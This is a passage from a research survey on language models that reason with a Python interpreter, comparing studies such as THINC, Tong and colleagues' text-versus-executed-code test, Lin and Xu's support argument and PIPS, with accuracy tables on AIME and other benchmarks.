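Bai and colleagues compared the original and trained models, each with and without code, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two sets of olympiad problems. The versions with code had much higher PASS@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on all four. At large k, the original model scored highest when given only a prompt offering it Python. The interpreter made more problems solvable, while training mainly made the model solve them more often. The effect of training matters more in practice, because a user with 64 different answers would still have to find the right one. The trained model did much worse when it could not run code, so it had come to rely on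 the interpreter.

Li and colleagues got a different result with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised PASS@k at every k they tested, with the largest gains at small k. Their starting model had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so the two experiments are hard to compare directly.

The solutions were also short. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the olympiad set, and the average solution length.

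| Model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' model, with code | 34.4 | 1,726 |
| Qwen3-8B, text, cut off at 10,000 tokens | 33.0 | 9,705 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, text | 44.7 | 13,831 |

The model with code typically outlined its approach, wrote one program and answered, while the text models tried several methods and rechecked their work. It used an eighth as many tokens as the DeepSeek model but scored 10 points lower. The tie with Qwen3-8B is misleading because the cut-off ended many of that model's solutions early. Qwen3-8B scored 44.6% on AIME 2024 here, but Luo and colleagues list it at 76.0%.

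A program that runs without error is only weak evidence of a correct answer. Bai and colleagues examined 960 solutions to AIME problems and found that at least one program had failed in 64% of the 615 wrong solutions, compared with 39% of the 345 correct ones. Failures were therefore a bad sign overall, but in the other 36% of wrong solutions every program had run without error. Bai and colleagues suggest that an error message can help by making the model reconsider, while a plausible output ends the search too soon.

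Code brought large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and reinforcement learning increased them, but the gain in geometry was small even after training. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the need to set up the right picture first, because exact calculation doesn't help if the picture is wrong. Checking answers with code also hardly helped GPT-4 Code Interpreter in geometry, so the weakness appears in both prompted and trained models.

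### Calculating with code or verifying with it

Li and colleagues classify a program in a solution as calculation if it produces a new result, or as verification if it confirms a result the model had already worked out in text. They found that DeepSeek-R1 often wasted work by doing a long calculation in text before running code to check it, and by redoing the arithmetic in text after Python returned a result instead of relying on the output.

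Li and colleagues corrected these habits by editing the model's solutions to 30 older AIME problems. When the model began a tedious calculation, they inserted a sentence suggesting Python and opened a code block. When it started to doubt a result, they inserted a reminder that Python's arithmetic is reliable. In one problem about two volumes, the two insertions saved about 5,000 tokens. The model could still question the logic of its code, since running code in Python does not verify its logic. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the 30 edited solutions, had it attempt 820 more problems, and trained it again on the solutions that were correct and showed neither habit.

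For comparison, another model was trained on 800 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after a single general hint to use Python. DeepSeek-V3 then classified the programs that each model wrote.

| Training | Calculating | Verifying | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hint | 31.8% | 68.2% | 81.8% |
| Edited solutions | 51.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% |

The exact shares are uncertain because another passage in the paper gives 82.4% as the verification share for the first model. The two models were equally accurate over five benchmarks, and the original model without tools averaged 77.5%. Calculating more and verifying less therefore made the model more efficient but not more accurate. On AIME 2024, the model trained on edited solutions needed 40% to 50% fewer tokens for similar accuracy, which matters when tokens are limited.

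### THINC: reasoning mainly in code

Hwang and colleagues also see after-the-fact verification as a weakness, along with two others in solutions that alternate between text and code. The model sometimes makes an arithmetic error in text and copies the wrong number into its next program, where the interpreter cannot detect it. It also tends to describe an algorithm in full sentences and then repeat it in Python.

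In THINC (short for "Thinking in Code"), the model writes one short plan, then a series of programs with nothing between them except their outputs, and then the answer. The only sentences after the plan are comments inside the code. This resembles PAL, except that a THINC model receives each program's output before it writes the next program.

One solution printed in the THINC paper is for an AIME 2026 problem that asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. The model rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and plans to try all pairs. Its first program loops through the pairs with b greater than a, collects every value of a + b + ab that is at most 100, and counts the different ones. It returns 70, the correct answer. The rewritten expression makes this easy to confirm by hand. For each such integer n, n + 1 must be a product of two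 different factors above 1. Of the 100 numbers from 2 to 101, this rules out the 26 primes and the four squares of primes (4, 9, 25 and 49), which leaves 70. The model still wrote four more programs, which changed the loop, counted odd and even values, repeated the count with the rewritten expression and listed the 30 missing numbers. THINC removes the habit of using code to check reasoning done in text, but most of the programs the model writes can still be checks.

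Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, wrote the example solutions, guided by a prompt with three solved problems. Hwang and colleagues kept a solution only if it was correct, it had at least three programs, all of them ran, and its plan took up less than half of its tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the remaining 12,200 solutions. The prompt told Qwen3.5-27B that variables did not carry over from one program to the next, so it had to retype any earlier results it needed. Retyping a number can introduce a value grounding error, such as a copying mistake.

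Fine-tuning alone made the models worse. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% when only prompted to use Python, but 48.1% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised its average to 78.1%, with eight attempts per problem and a program limit that rose from 20 to 40.

**Results.** Hwang and colleagues tested the models on three years of AIME, the February 2025 round of HMMT (a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT) and BeyondAIME, a harder set in the same style. Each model made 16 attempts per problem, with at most 32,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for most of the larger models.

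| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Text only* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 79.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.4 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 90.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 75.2 |
| *With Python* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B, THINC prompt | 74.8 | 64.0 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 45.7 | 64.7 |
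| ReTool-32B | 65.8 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 47.1 | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| rStar2-Agent-14B | 79.0 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 50.4 | 37.4 | 61.5 |
| ASTER-4B | 78.8 | 84.6 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| THINC-4B | 88.3 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 78.1 |

THINC-4B has the highest average. It outscores Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which has about 60 times as many parameters, on every set except AIME 2024. The smaller THINC-1.7B averages 42.8%, compared with 32.2% for the model it started from.

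The comparison with ASTER-4B is the most informative about the format, because ASTER-4B starts from the same model and has similar training but mixes text and code throughout. THINC-4B leads it by about 4 points on average, with fewer programs per solution (6.1 against 11.1) and slightly shorter solutions. The lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (78.1 ± 4.4 for THINC-4B and 73.8 ± 4.7 for ASTER-4B). On single AIME sets the intervals are about 9 to 11 points either way, because each set has only 30 problems and repeated attempts don't make up for that. On AIME 2025, HMMT and BeyondAIME, THINC-4B leads by 2.1 points or less.

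Some of the other comparisons favor THINC-4B. The 27-billion-parameter model had seen the required answer format in only three examples, so its 64.7% probably understates its ability. ReTool-32B comes from an older generation of models. The 32,000-token limit probably also hurts text-only models more, since they write longer solutions. The strongest result is the 86.0% on AIME 2026, because the contest took place after the release of the July 2025 model on which Hwang and colleagues built THINC-4B.

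To test whether THINC-4B relies on its code, Hwang and colleagues counted the solutions whose final answer appears in the output of at least one program. This was true of 99.2% of solutions from THINC-4B, 88.4% from ReTool and 74.3% from rStar2-Agent. THINC-4B also wrote the most code, at 349 lines per solution, compared with 261 for ReTool and 102 for ASTER.

The measure is generous because it counts chance matches and programs that only confirm a result from the plan. In the AIME 2026 example, the second program printed all 70 values it had found, including 67 of the 90 two-digit numbers, so most two-digit answers would have matched. Still, the high figure shows that THINC-4B rarely gives an answer that its programs never produced.

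A model that cannot write text between programs might get stuck when one crashes, so Hwang and colleagues measured how often solutions still reached the right answer after their first programs had all failed. THINC-4B recovered in 64% to 69% of cases after one, two or three failures in a row, and in 33.3% after five. ASTER fell from 52.1% after one failure to 18.5% after five, and rStar2-Agent fell from 39.1% to 0%. The figures for long runs of failures probably rest on few cases, and each model failed on a different set of problems. Still, THINC-4B's recovery is notable because its example solutions contained no crashes.

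Hwang and colleagues have tested the format only on small models and mostly on competition math. On the GPQA science questions, THINC-4B scored 66.5% and its starting model, reasoning in text, scored 66.3%, so the training brought almost no gain.

### What distinguishes effective code use

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, looked for behaviors that distinguish models that use an interpreter well from those that use it poorly. They compared three models on SymBench, a set of puzzles and symbolic problems. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%.

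The "extrinsic" properties are marker words. Relative to text length, Qwen3-8B used words such as "so", "let", "check" and "wait" much more often than the other two models. The "intrinsic" properties are four behaviors, which a larger model identified in the solutions: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failed approach, working backward from the goal, and splitting the problem into parts. Qwen3-8B showed all four more often. The models differed least in splitting problems into parts, which all three did often. The clearest difference was in abandoning a failed approach, which occurred in 44% of Qwen3-8B's solutions and in 9% and 7% of the others'.

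Comparing three models cannot show that these habits cause the better results, because Qwen3-8B differs from the other two in many ways, including its training in long reasoning. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore tried to induce the habits. Forcing Qwen3-8B to continue with "let" when it tried to stop thinking, twice per problem, raised its score by 1.2 points on math and 3.2 on optimization problems. Using "wait" instead did not help on any of the six types of problem. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on almost everything.

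They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite ReTool's example solutions to include the four behaviors, then trained three models with and without the change. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | ReTool | ReTool with added behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7 | 49.5 |
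| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

Adding the behaviors raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4.8 points, reported as a relative gain of 10.7%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by only 1.2. Qwen3-8B lost 8.4 points even though it showed the intended behaviors. Its solutions became much shorter after fine-tuning, and it used fewer marker words than the version without the added behaviors. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning stage on the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet learned to reason at length, the added behaviors helped again. As with ReTool on the DeepSeek model, example solutions helped most in models with few reasoning habits of their own, and seem to have overwritten better habits in a model that already had them.

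## Does the gain come from writing code or from running it?

Unlike a model that reasons in text, a model with an interpreter writes its solution as a program and has other software run it. PAL's test without an interpreter could not separate the effects of these two differences, because it left the model no room for intermediate steps. A fairer test lets the model work through its own program in text before it answers. Tong, Feng and colleagues ran this test in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (ICML 2026).

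### Text, simulated code and executed code

Each model in the experiment solved every problem in two ways. In one, it reasoned in ordinary language and was not allowed to write code. In the other, it wrote a Python program, worked out in text what the program would return, and gave that as its answer. Tong and colleagues then ran the same program in Python to get a third answer. Because the simulated and executed answers come from identical code, any difference between them comes from how the code was carried out.

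Suppose the task is to add two 20-digit numbers. The program is a single line, `return a + b`. To simulate it, the model has to add the numbers digit by digit, as it does when it reasons in text, so writing the program doesn't make the addition easier unless something runs it.

The 40 tasks include arithmetic on long numbers, textbook algorithms (sorting, searching and finding shortest paths), and NP-hard problems, which have no known exact algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. Tong and colleagues generated 1,113 problem instances and gave each to six models three times, with different random seeds, for 20,034 comparisons. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

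Accuracy was 17.21% in text, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. Writing the program made almost no difference by itself (the 95% confidence interval for the change from text to simulation is −0.30 to +0.61 points), but running it added 31.47 points. The table shows how often each combination occurred, as a percentage of all comparisons. Tong and colleagues report the two cells where the methods disagree, and the other two follow from the totals.

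| | Executed code right | Executed code wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.76 | 1.61 | 17.37 |
| Simulation wrong | 33.08 | 49.55 | 82.63 |
| Total | 48.84 | 51.16 | 100 |

When a program was correct, the model that wrote it got the right answer by simulating it only about a third of the time (15.76 of 48.84). In 1.61% of comparisons, the program failed but the simulation succeeded. Models noticed and repaired their own faulty code in at most that share of comparisons, because they may sometimes have ignored the code and answered from the question.

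More than half of the programs still failed when Python ran them. Of these failures, 70% returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% had a syntax error and 9% ran out of time. Most failures were therefore mistakes in the program, which an interpreter does not correct.

### Which tasks produce the gain

Tong and colleagues also group the tasks by how the standard algorithm's running time grows with problem size n. The table gives accuracy in percent and combines the three groups that scored zero.

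| Type of task | Tasks | Instances | Text | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (constant time) | 3 | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary search (log n) | 1 | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Linear time | 4 | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Quadratic time | 16 | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard | 6 | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| n log n, n² log n and n³ | 10 | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

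The arithmetic and NP-hard tasks make up nine of the 40 tasks but about half of the instances, and they produce roughly three-quarters of the gain from running code. An exact program helps most on these tasks, so a more even mix would have given a smaller average gain.

The ten tasks with a score of zero include sorting, which Python does correctly with one built-in function. That zero probably comes from a mismatch between the question, the answer format and the grading, so it is weak evidence about the models. Without the ten tasks, the three scores would be about 19%, 19% and 54%, so the pattern would remain.

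Part of the gain on NP-hard tasks may come from existing software libraries. The programs could use PuLP, a Python library that solves optimization problems, as well as SciPy and NumPy. A program can call such a library to do the whole search in one line. A model that simulates that line cannot follow the library's steps, because they are not in the program, so it has to find the best solution itself.

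Very low text scores also make it hard to see a benefit from writing code, because a slightly better way of setting out the solution won't correct many answers when a model fails nearly every instance. The arithmetic tasks are more informative because text scores were highest there, and simulation led by only 1 point on them. It led by 6.2 points on binary search, but that is a single task with 35 instances.

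These tasks also state exactly what to compute, so the model has little to plan. School word problems require more planning. On GSM8K, Program of Thoughts helped Codex far more than a calculator did, so much of the gain there probably came from writing the steps as code. Tong and colleagues' result is strong evidence about long, exact calculations but weak evidence about problems where the hard part is understanding the question.

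### The same test on stronger models

Most of the six models were small or already old in 2026, so Tong and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of up to 350 instances with two coding models and two stronger general models. The table shows the number of correct answers out of the number that counted.

| Model | Text | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 167/350 (47.7%) | 167/350 (47.7%) | 159/284 (56.0%) |
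| Qwen3-Coder | 104/344 (30.2%) | 94/350 (26.9%) | 168/299 (56.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 149/350 (42.6%) | 145/350 (41.4%) | 175/324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174/330 (52.7%) | 116/158 (73.4%) | 107/138 (77.5%) |

The totals differ because the researchers left out answers that their software could not parse. This especially affects Claude Opus 4.6, which has 330 usable text answers but only 138 from executed code. If every missing answer counted as wrong, executed code would score 30.6% and text 49.7%. The true result is probably somewhere between the reported scores and these, so the row for Opus doesn't support a conclusion. Under the same strict counting, Grok Code Fast 1 would score 2.3 points lower with executed code than with simulation.

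The result is clearest for GPT-5.4. Running its code beat simulating it by 12.6 points, or by 8.6 if missing answers count as wrong. Simulating the code did no better than reasoning in text. The gain was in the same direction as in the main experiment, but less than half as large.

### What the linear model assumes

Tong and colleagues add a mathematical argument for why code should be at least as good as text as a way of writing down a solution. They divide a written solution into a core B, which determines the answer, and surface details U, such as variable names or phrasing. The answer is

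Y = θ·B + ε

where θ is a set of fixed weights and ε is random noise. A program contains B and U. A text solution contains the same B, but its surface is U + η, where η is the extra variation that ordinary language allows. On average, η is zero whatever the core and the code's surface are, so it carries no information about the answer.

The argument then considers a predictor that estimates Y as a weighted sum of these parts. If the surface is a single number and the predictor gives it the weight v, then

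expected squared error = error from the core + v² × variance of the surface

Suppose the surface details have a variance of 1 in code and 3 in text. For a predictor with v = 0.5, they add 0.25 to the error with code and 0.75 with text. For a predictor with v = 0, which ignores surface details as the best predictor does, they add nothing in either case. Code is therefore never worse than text.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that text is code plus noise. The assumption fails if a model's text contains a useful idea that its program leaves out, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Language models are also not linear predictors. The theorem is compatible with both a tie and a large lead for code, so the tie in the experiment does little to confirm it.

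They tested the assumption more directly by having models translate their programs into text. A model then answered each question with either the translated text or its own earlier text reasoning in the prompt. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two in the main test. But in a more detailed test with Claude Haiku 4.5, translated text did worse in every setting. Accuracy was 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with the model's own reasoning, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translations, depending on how many examples the translator saw. Some of that gap may come from poor translation, since more examples generally narrowed it. The original text may also have contained something useful that the program lacked.

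### Solutions that text cannot reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a formal argument about what an interpreter allows a model to do. It starts from the support of a model, the set of all solutions y that the model can write for a problem x with a probability above zero:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so this set includes nearly everything. The empirical support is more useful, as it includes only solutions whose probability is at least some threshold ε. Lin and Xu claim that, for some problems and some ε, the empirical support of a model with a tool contains every solution in a text-only model's empirical support, plus others.

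The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a problem asks for the string assigned to x. A model with access to the oracle can look it up, but a text-only model has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the string has 20 bits and the model with access writes a correct solution half the time, the text-only model writes the same solution about once in two million attempts. With ε = 0.01, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with access but not in that of the text-only model.

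The proof assumes that both systems use the same language model, so the tool is the only difference. It also relies on a problem that reasoning alone cannot solve, because a random string cannot be deduced. Solving it is closer to looking up a fact than to doing arithmetic, because a model can in principle do any calculation that Python can if it writes enough steps.

The proof also has a smaller gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model loses nothing by having the tool because it can always choose not to call it. This gives every text solution a probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. A model that almost always writes code could give solutions it used to find in text a probability below ε.

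Their second argument, about length, is more relevant to ordinary calculation. They call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can write at least one solution that uses it and fits into B tokens, including the prompt and the tool's output. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the same checks in text, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million tokens, and a limit of 16,384 tokens would cover only about 1,600 numbers. For any budget, there is a problem large enough that only the loop fits.

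A text-only model may have a better strategy than a program does. To find the bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, a program can try every base up to 1,000. A text-only model can instead write the two numbers as b + 7 and 9b + 7 and notice that 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7) = 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. Since b + 7 is more than 16, it can only be 28 or 56, which gives the bases 21 and 49. An interpreter matters most when no such shortcut exists or the model can't find one.

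The argument also covers only the tokens needed to carry out the algorithm. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a single NumPy call can solve. But if the question lists the million coefficients, the model has to read them and copy them into the program, and both steps use up its token budget. Code does save tokens when the program can generate its data from a rule or load it from a file.

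### Testing the argument on Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B to use Python, and compared it with Qwen3-8B reasoning in text. They tested both on AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Test set | Code, 1 attempt | Text, 1 attempt | Code, 256 attempts | Text, 256 attempts |
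|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH subset | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The model with code solved more problems than the text-only model, however many attempts each had. On the Omni-MATH subset, 15.4% of the problems (about 79) were solvable only with code and 1.8% (about nine) only in text. Those nine could be due to luck, or the trained model could have become less likely to write solutions to them.

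The comparison favors code because the text model apparently did not get the extra training and because both models had to finish within 16,384 tokens, which hurts text more. Luo and colleagues list Qwen3-8B in text at 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 67.3% on AIME 2025, only 1 to 2 points below Lin and Xu's model with code. Much of the single-attempt lead therefore probably comes from the length limit. This fits the argument about tokens, under which code's advantage should be largest when tokens are scarce.

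Lin and Xu also asked whether code helps only with problems that suit a program. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract) to 5 (solvable with a textbook algorithm). Code's lead was largest on the highest-rated problems, but it was still about 9 points on problems rated 2.5 or lower, with 256 attempts. They conclude that the interpreter is more than a calculator. Some of those 9 points may come from the extra training instead.

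One of their examples shows how a model can turn an abstract problem into a computation. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, with a and b different, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. How many pairs (m, n) up to 100 are possible? With x = a/(a + b), the model derived the equation

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and returned 940. The equation covers only polygons that contain the circle's center. It misses, for example, a triangle with sides of about 1.9715, 1 and 1, whose corners lie on a circle of radius 2.97. Python ran the program correctly, so if the problem allows such shapes, the mistake is a logic error that no interpreter would catch.

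Using the interpreter more did not raise accuracy. Lin and Xu tried to make the model write code earlier. They first added a bonus to the reward, but this made training collapse. When every attempt at a problem is correct, the rewards differ only in the bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales this difference up to a full-size signal and penalizes about half of the correct attempts. Lin and Xu fixed this by adding a small, capped bonus after the division. The model's first program then moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the average number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

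### Leading models with and without Python

Companies sometimes publish scores for the same model with and without tools, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. Luo and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 88.9% on AIME 2025 without tools and 98.4% with them. Both figures match OpenAI's own. OpenAI (2025) gave the score with Python when it released o3 and o4-mini in April, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave the score without tools in August.

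The table adds two open-weight models from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), also by OpenAI, at their highest reasoning effort. It also adds Gemini 3 Pro, with scores from Google's benchmark table as quoted in The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*.

| Model, AIME 2025 | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 86% |
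| o4-mini | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.5 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.7 | 98.7 | 7.0 | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 100% |

The gains are small in points because these models were already close to the maximum. They are large as a share of the remaining errors, although a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points is only about two or three of the 30 problems. OpenAI warns against comparing scores with tools to the scores of models without them, since a computer makes the contest considerably easier. That is a good reason not to rank different models this way, but comparing one model's scores with and without tools still shows the effect of the computer.

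The gpt-oss models can reason for a short, medium or long time, so their scores also show how the gain changes as a model reasons longer. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 in percent.

| Reasoning effort | 120b, no tools | 120b, tools | 20b, no tools | 20b, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4 | 72.9 | 37.1 | 57.5 |
| Medium | 80.0 | 91.6 | 72.1 | 90.4 |
| High | 92.5 | 97.9 | 91.7 | 98.7 |

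For the larger model, the gain from tools shrinks from 22.5 points at low effort to 5.4 at high effort. Moving from low to high effort without tools adds 42.1 points, almost twice what tools add at low effort. Longer reasoning therefore replaces much of what the interpreter does, though it uses more tokens. It doesn't replace all of it, since tools still removed most of the errors that remained at high effort. The results for AIME 2024 are less clear, because tools added only 0.8 points for the larger model at high effort.

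The benefit of tools depends on the subject. On the GPQA science questions, tools never added more than 2.7 points for either model. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates its participants, tools raised the larger model's rating from 2463 to 2622 at high reasoning effort. They lowered the smaller model's rating from 1366 to 1251 at low effort, so a model that reasons only briefly may not use them well.

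Open models of different sizes show a similar decline. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to use an interpreter and report their scores alongside those of Alibaba's text-only thinking versions. On AIME 2025, the interpreter model led by 17.4 points at 8 billion parameters (84.7% against 67.3%) and by 1.4 at 30 billion (86.4% against 85.0%), but trailed by 1.5 at 235 billion (90.8% against 92.3%). The training differs within each pair, and the largest model had no reinforcement learning with the interpreter, so these figures don't isolate the effect of Python. They do suggest that using an interpreter no longer reliably gives an advantage over a large model that reasons well in text.

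Such comparisons are rarer for the models of 2026. Models already score close to the maximum on AIME, and companies often report harder tests only with tools or only without them. OpenAI's earlier announcement of GPT-5 gave results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, only with Python. Its *GPT-6 Astra*, from 2026, reports 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, but gives no score without them. It also reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, without stating whether the model could run code. MathArena's newest scores don't measure the gain either, because every model there can now use Python.

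## Problems that do not fit a program

An interpreter helps most when a question has something to calculate. Some questions are hard for another reason, such as one that Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, use as an illustration. The question lists three plums, two peaches, one apple, one orange, one pepper and a violin, and asks for the number of fruits. The addition is trivial, but Python has no function that knows what a fruit is. A model using PAL's method might write:

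```
fruits = {"orange": 1, "peach": 2, "apple": 1, "plum": 3}
answer = sum(fruits.values())
```

The interpreter returns 7, which is correct. But the model left out the pepper when it wrote the first line, a decision it would also have had to make in prose. If it had counted the pepper as a fruit, as a botanist would, the program would have run without an error and returned 8.

Sometimes the model writes its guess directly into the code. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) shows a program written to answer a question about a picture of simple objects: how many large things are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball? The model set two variables to zero, described the picture in its comments, and then overwrote the variables with 2 and 1. The program returned 3, apparently by adding them, but the right answer is 1. The comments list the same blue sphere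 under both conditions, so the model had found an object that met both but added the two counts instead of counting the overlap.

Stein and colleagues call a program trivial if the model hard-coded the answer. With a Program of Thoughts (PoT) prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote trivial programs for more than half of the questions in tasks that a real program could mostly solve. Another 11.5% of its programs returned the wrong type of value, and 6.3% had syntax errors.

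Hard-coding answers did less damage than these other faults. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points where Stein and colleagues' method replaced a hard-coded answer with a computed one, and by 20.0 points where it repaired a syntax error. This makes sense because a guess inside a program is about as accurate as the same guess in text. The main harm is that a hard-coded answer looks computed.

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* that perception and human intent "are not themselves code", although a program can record them, check them or act on them.

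### Which programs help a model learn

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, looked for a property of the code itself that predicts whether it helps. They score each program by multiplying a structure score and a logic score:

structure = S(average of three standardized measurements)

logic = S(D × V)

The function S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The three measurements are the number of nodes, the number of different kinds of node, and the depth of the program's syntax tree, which shows how its expressions nest. Standardizing means subtracting the average over all the programs and dividing by the standard deviation, so a typical program gets a structure score of about 0.5.

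D measures how hard the program is to read, and V how much it branches:

D = (different operators ÷ 2) × (all operands ÷ different operands)

V = connections − blocks + 2

The blocks and connections are those of a flow chart of the program. A program that runs straight through has V = 1, and each loop or condition adds 1. Take this solution to the tennis-ball problem:

```
balls = 5
bought = 2 * 3
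answer = balls + bought
```

The program uses three different operators (=, * and +) and eight operands, six of them different, so D is 1.5 × 8/6 = 2. With V = 1, the logic score is S(2), or 0.88. If D stayed at 2, adding a loop with a condition inside it would raise V to 3 and the logic score to 0.998. The logic score therefore differs little between moderately complex and very complex programs, so the ranking of these programs must depend mostly on the structure score.

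Bi and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 60,000 math problems with solutions in code, and sorted them into low, medium and high complexity. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, each on 1,700 problems from a single group. On GSM8K, SVAMP and two other sets of word problems, the models trained on medium-complexity programs did best, though the differences almost disappeared in the largest models. Low-complexity programs were mostly flat text with little code, much like the hard-coded programs above, while high-complexity ones were full of function definitions and nested conditions.

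The study varied the training data, not the method a model uses on a question, so despite its title it offers little evidence about which problems suit a program. Its comparison of complexity levels covered only math word problems, although Bi and colleagues separately used the complexity score to filter training data for writing code, which raised a model's accuracy from 50.0% to 55.0%. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 medium-complexity problems scored 40.4% on GSM8K, compared with 8.6% for the general-purpose Vicuna model. Vicuna had no comparable training in math, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

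### Choosing text or code for each question

A system can choose a method for each question, depending on whether the question suits a program. XoT did this in 2023 with a planning step, which added little. Stein and colleagues made a more elaborate attempt with Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS).

PIPS chooses between code and text before the model tries to solve the problem. The model first answers ten questions about its own chances, each with a probability. They cover whether simple code could express the whole solution, whether a first attempt would run without debugging, and whether code would be more reliable than text overall, among other things. A small classifier then uses the ten probabilities to pick a method. Stein and colleagues fitted the classifier's weights on 20% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

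PIPS can choose text for one question and code for another within the same task. In a word-sorting task, it chose text to find the first step with a mistake in a model's written attempt to sort a list, and code to sort a list by a new alphabet in which c and m come last.

If PIPS chooses code, the model first writes down the relevant facts as structured data, such as a list of the objects in a picture with their colors and positions. It then writes a program that takes this data as input. An evaluator, made up of a language model and an interpreter, checks the program for problems such as ignoring the input, returning the wrong type or giving an implausible result. The model revises the data or the program until the evaluator finds no problems or the process reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and no step compares the answer with a known one.

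Stein and colleagues tested PIPS on 30 benchmarks, including the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard, and questions about pictures, family relations and olympiad math. Their main measure is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. For example, the ordinary mean of 10% and 90% is 50%, but the harmonic mean is 18%. The table gives both means in percent, with the ordinary means calculated from the paper's scores for each benchmark.

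| Model | Mean | CoT | PoT | PIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Harmonic | 10.7 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | 30.9 | 29.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Harmonic | 21.1 | 29.7 | 30.5 |
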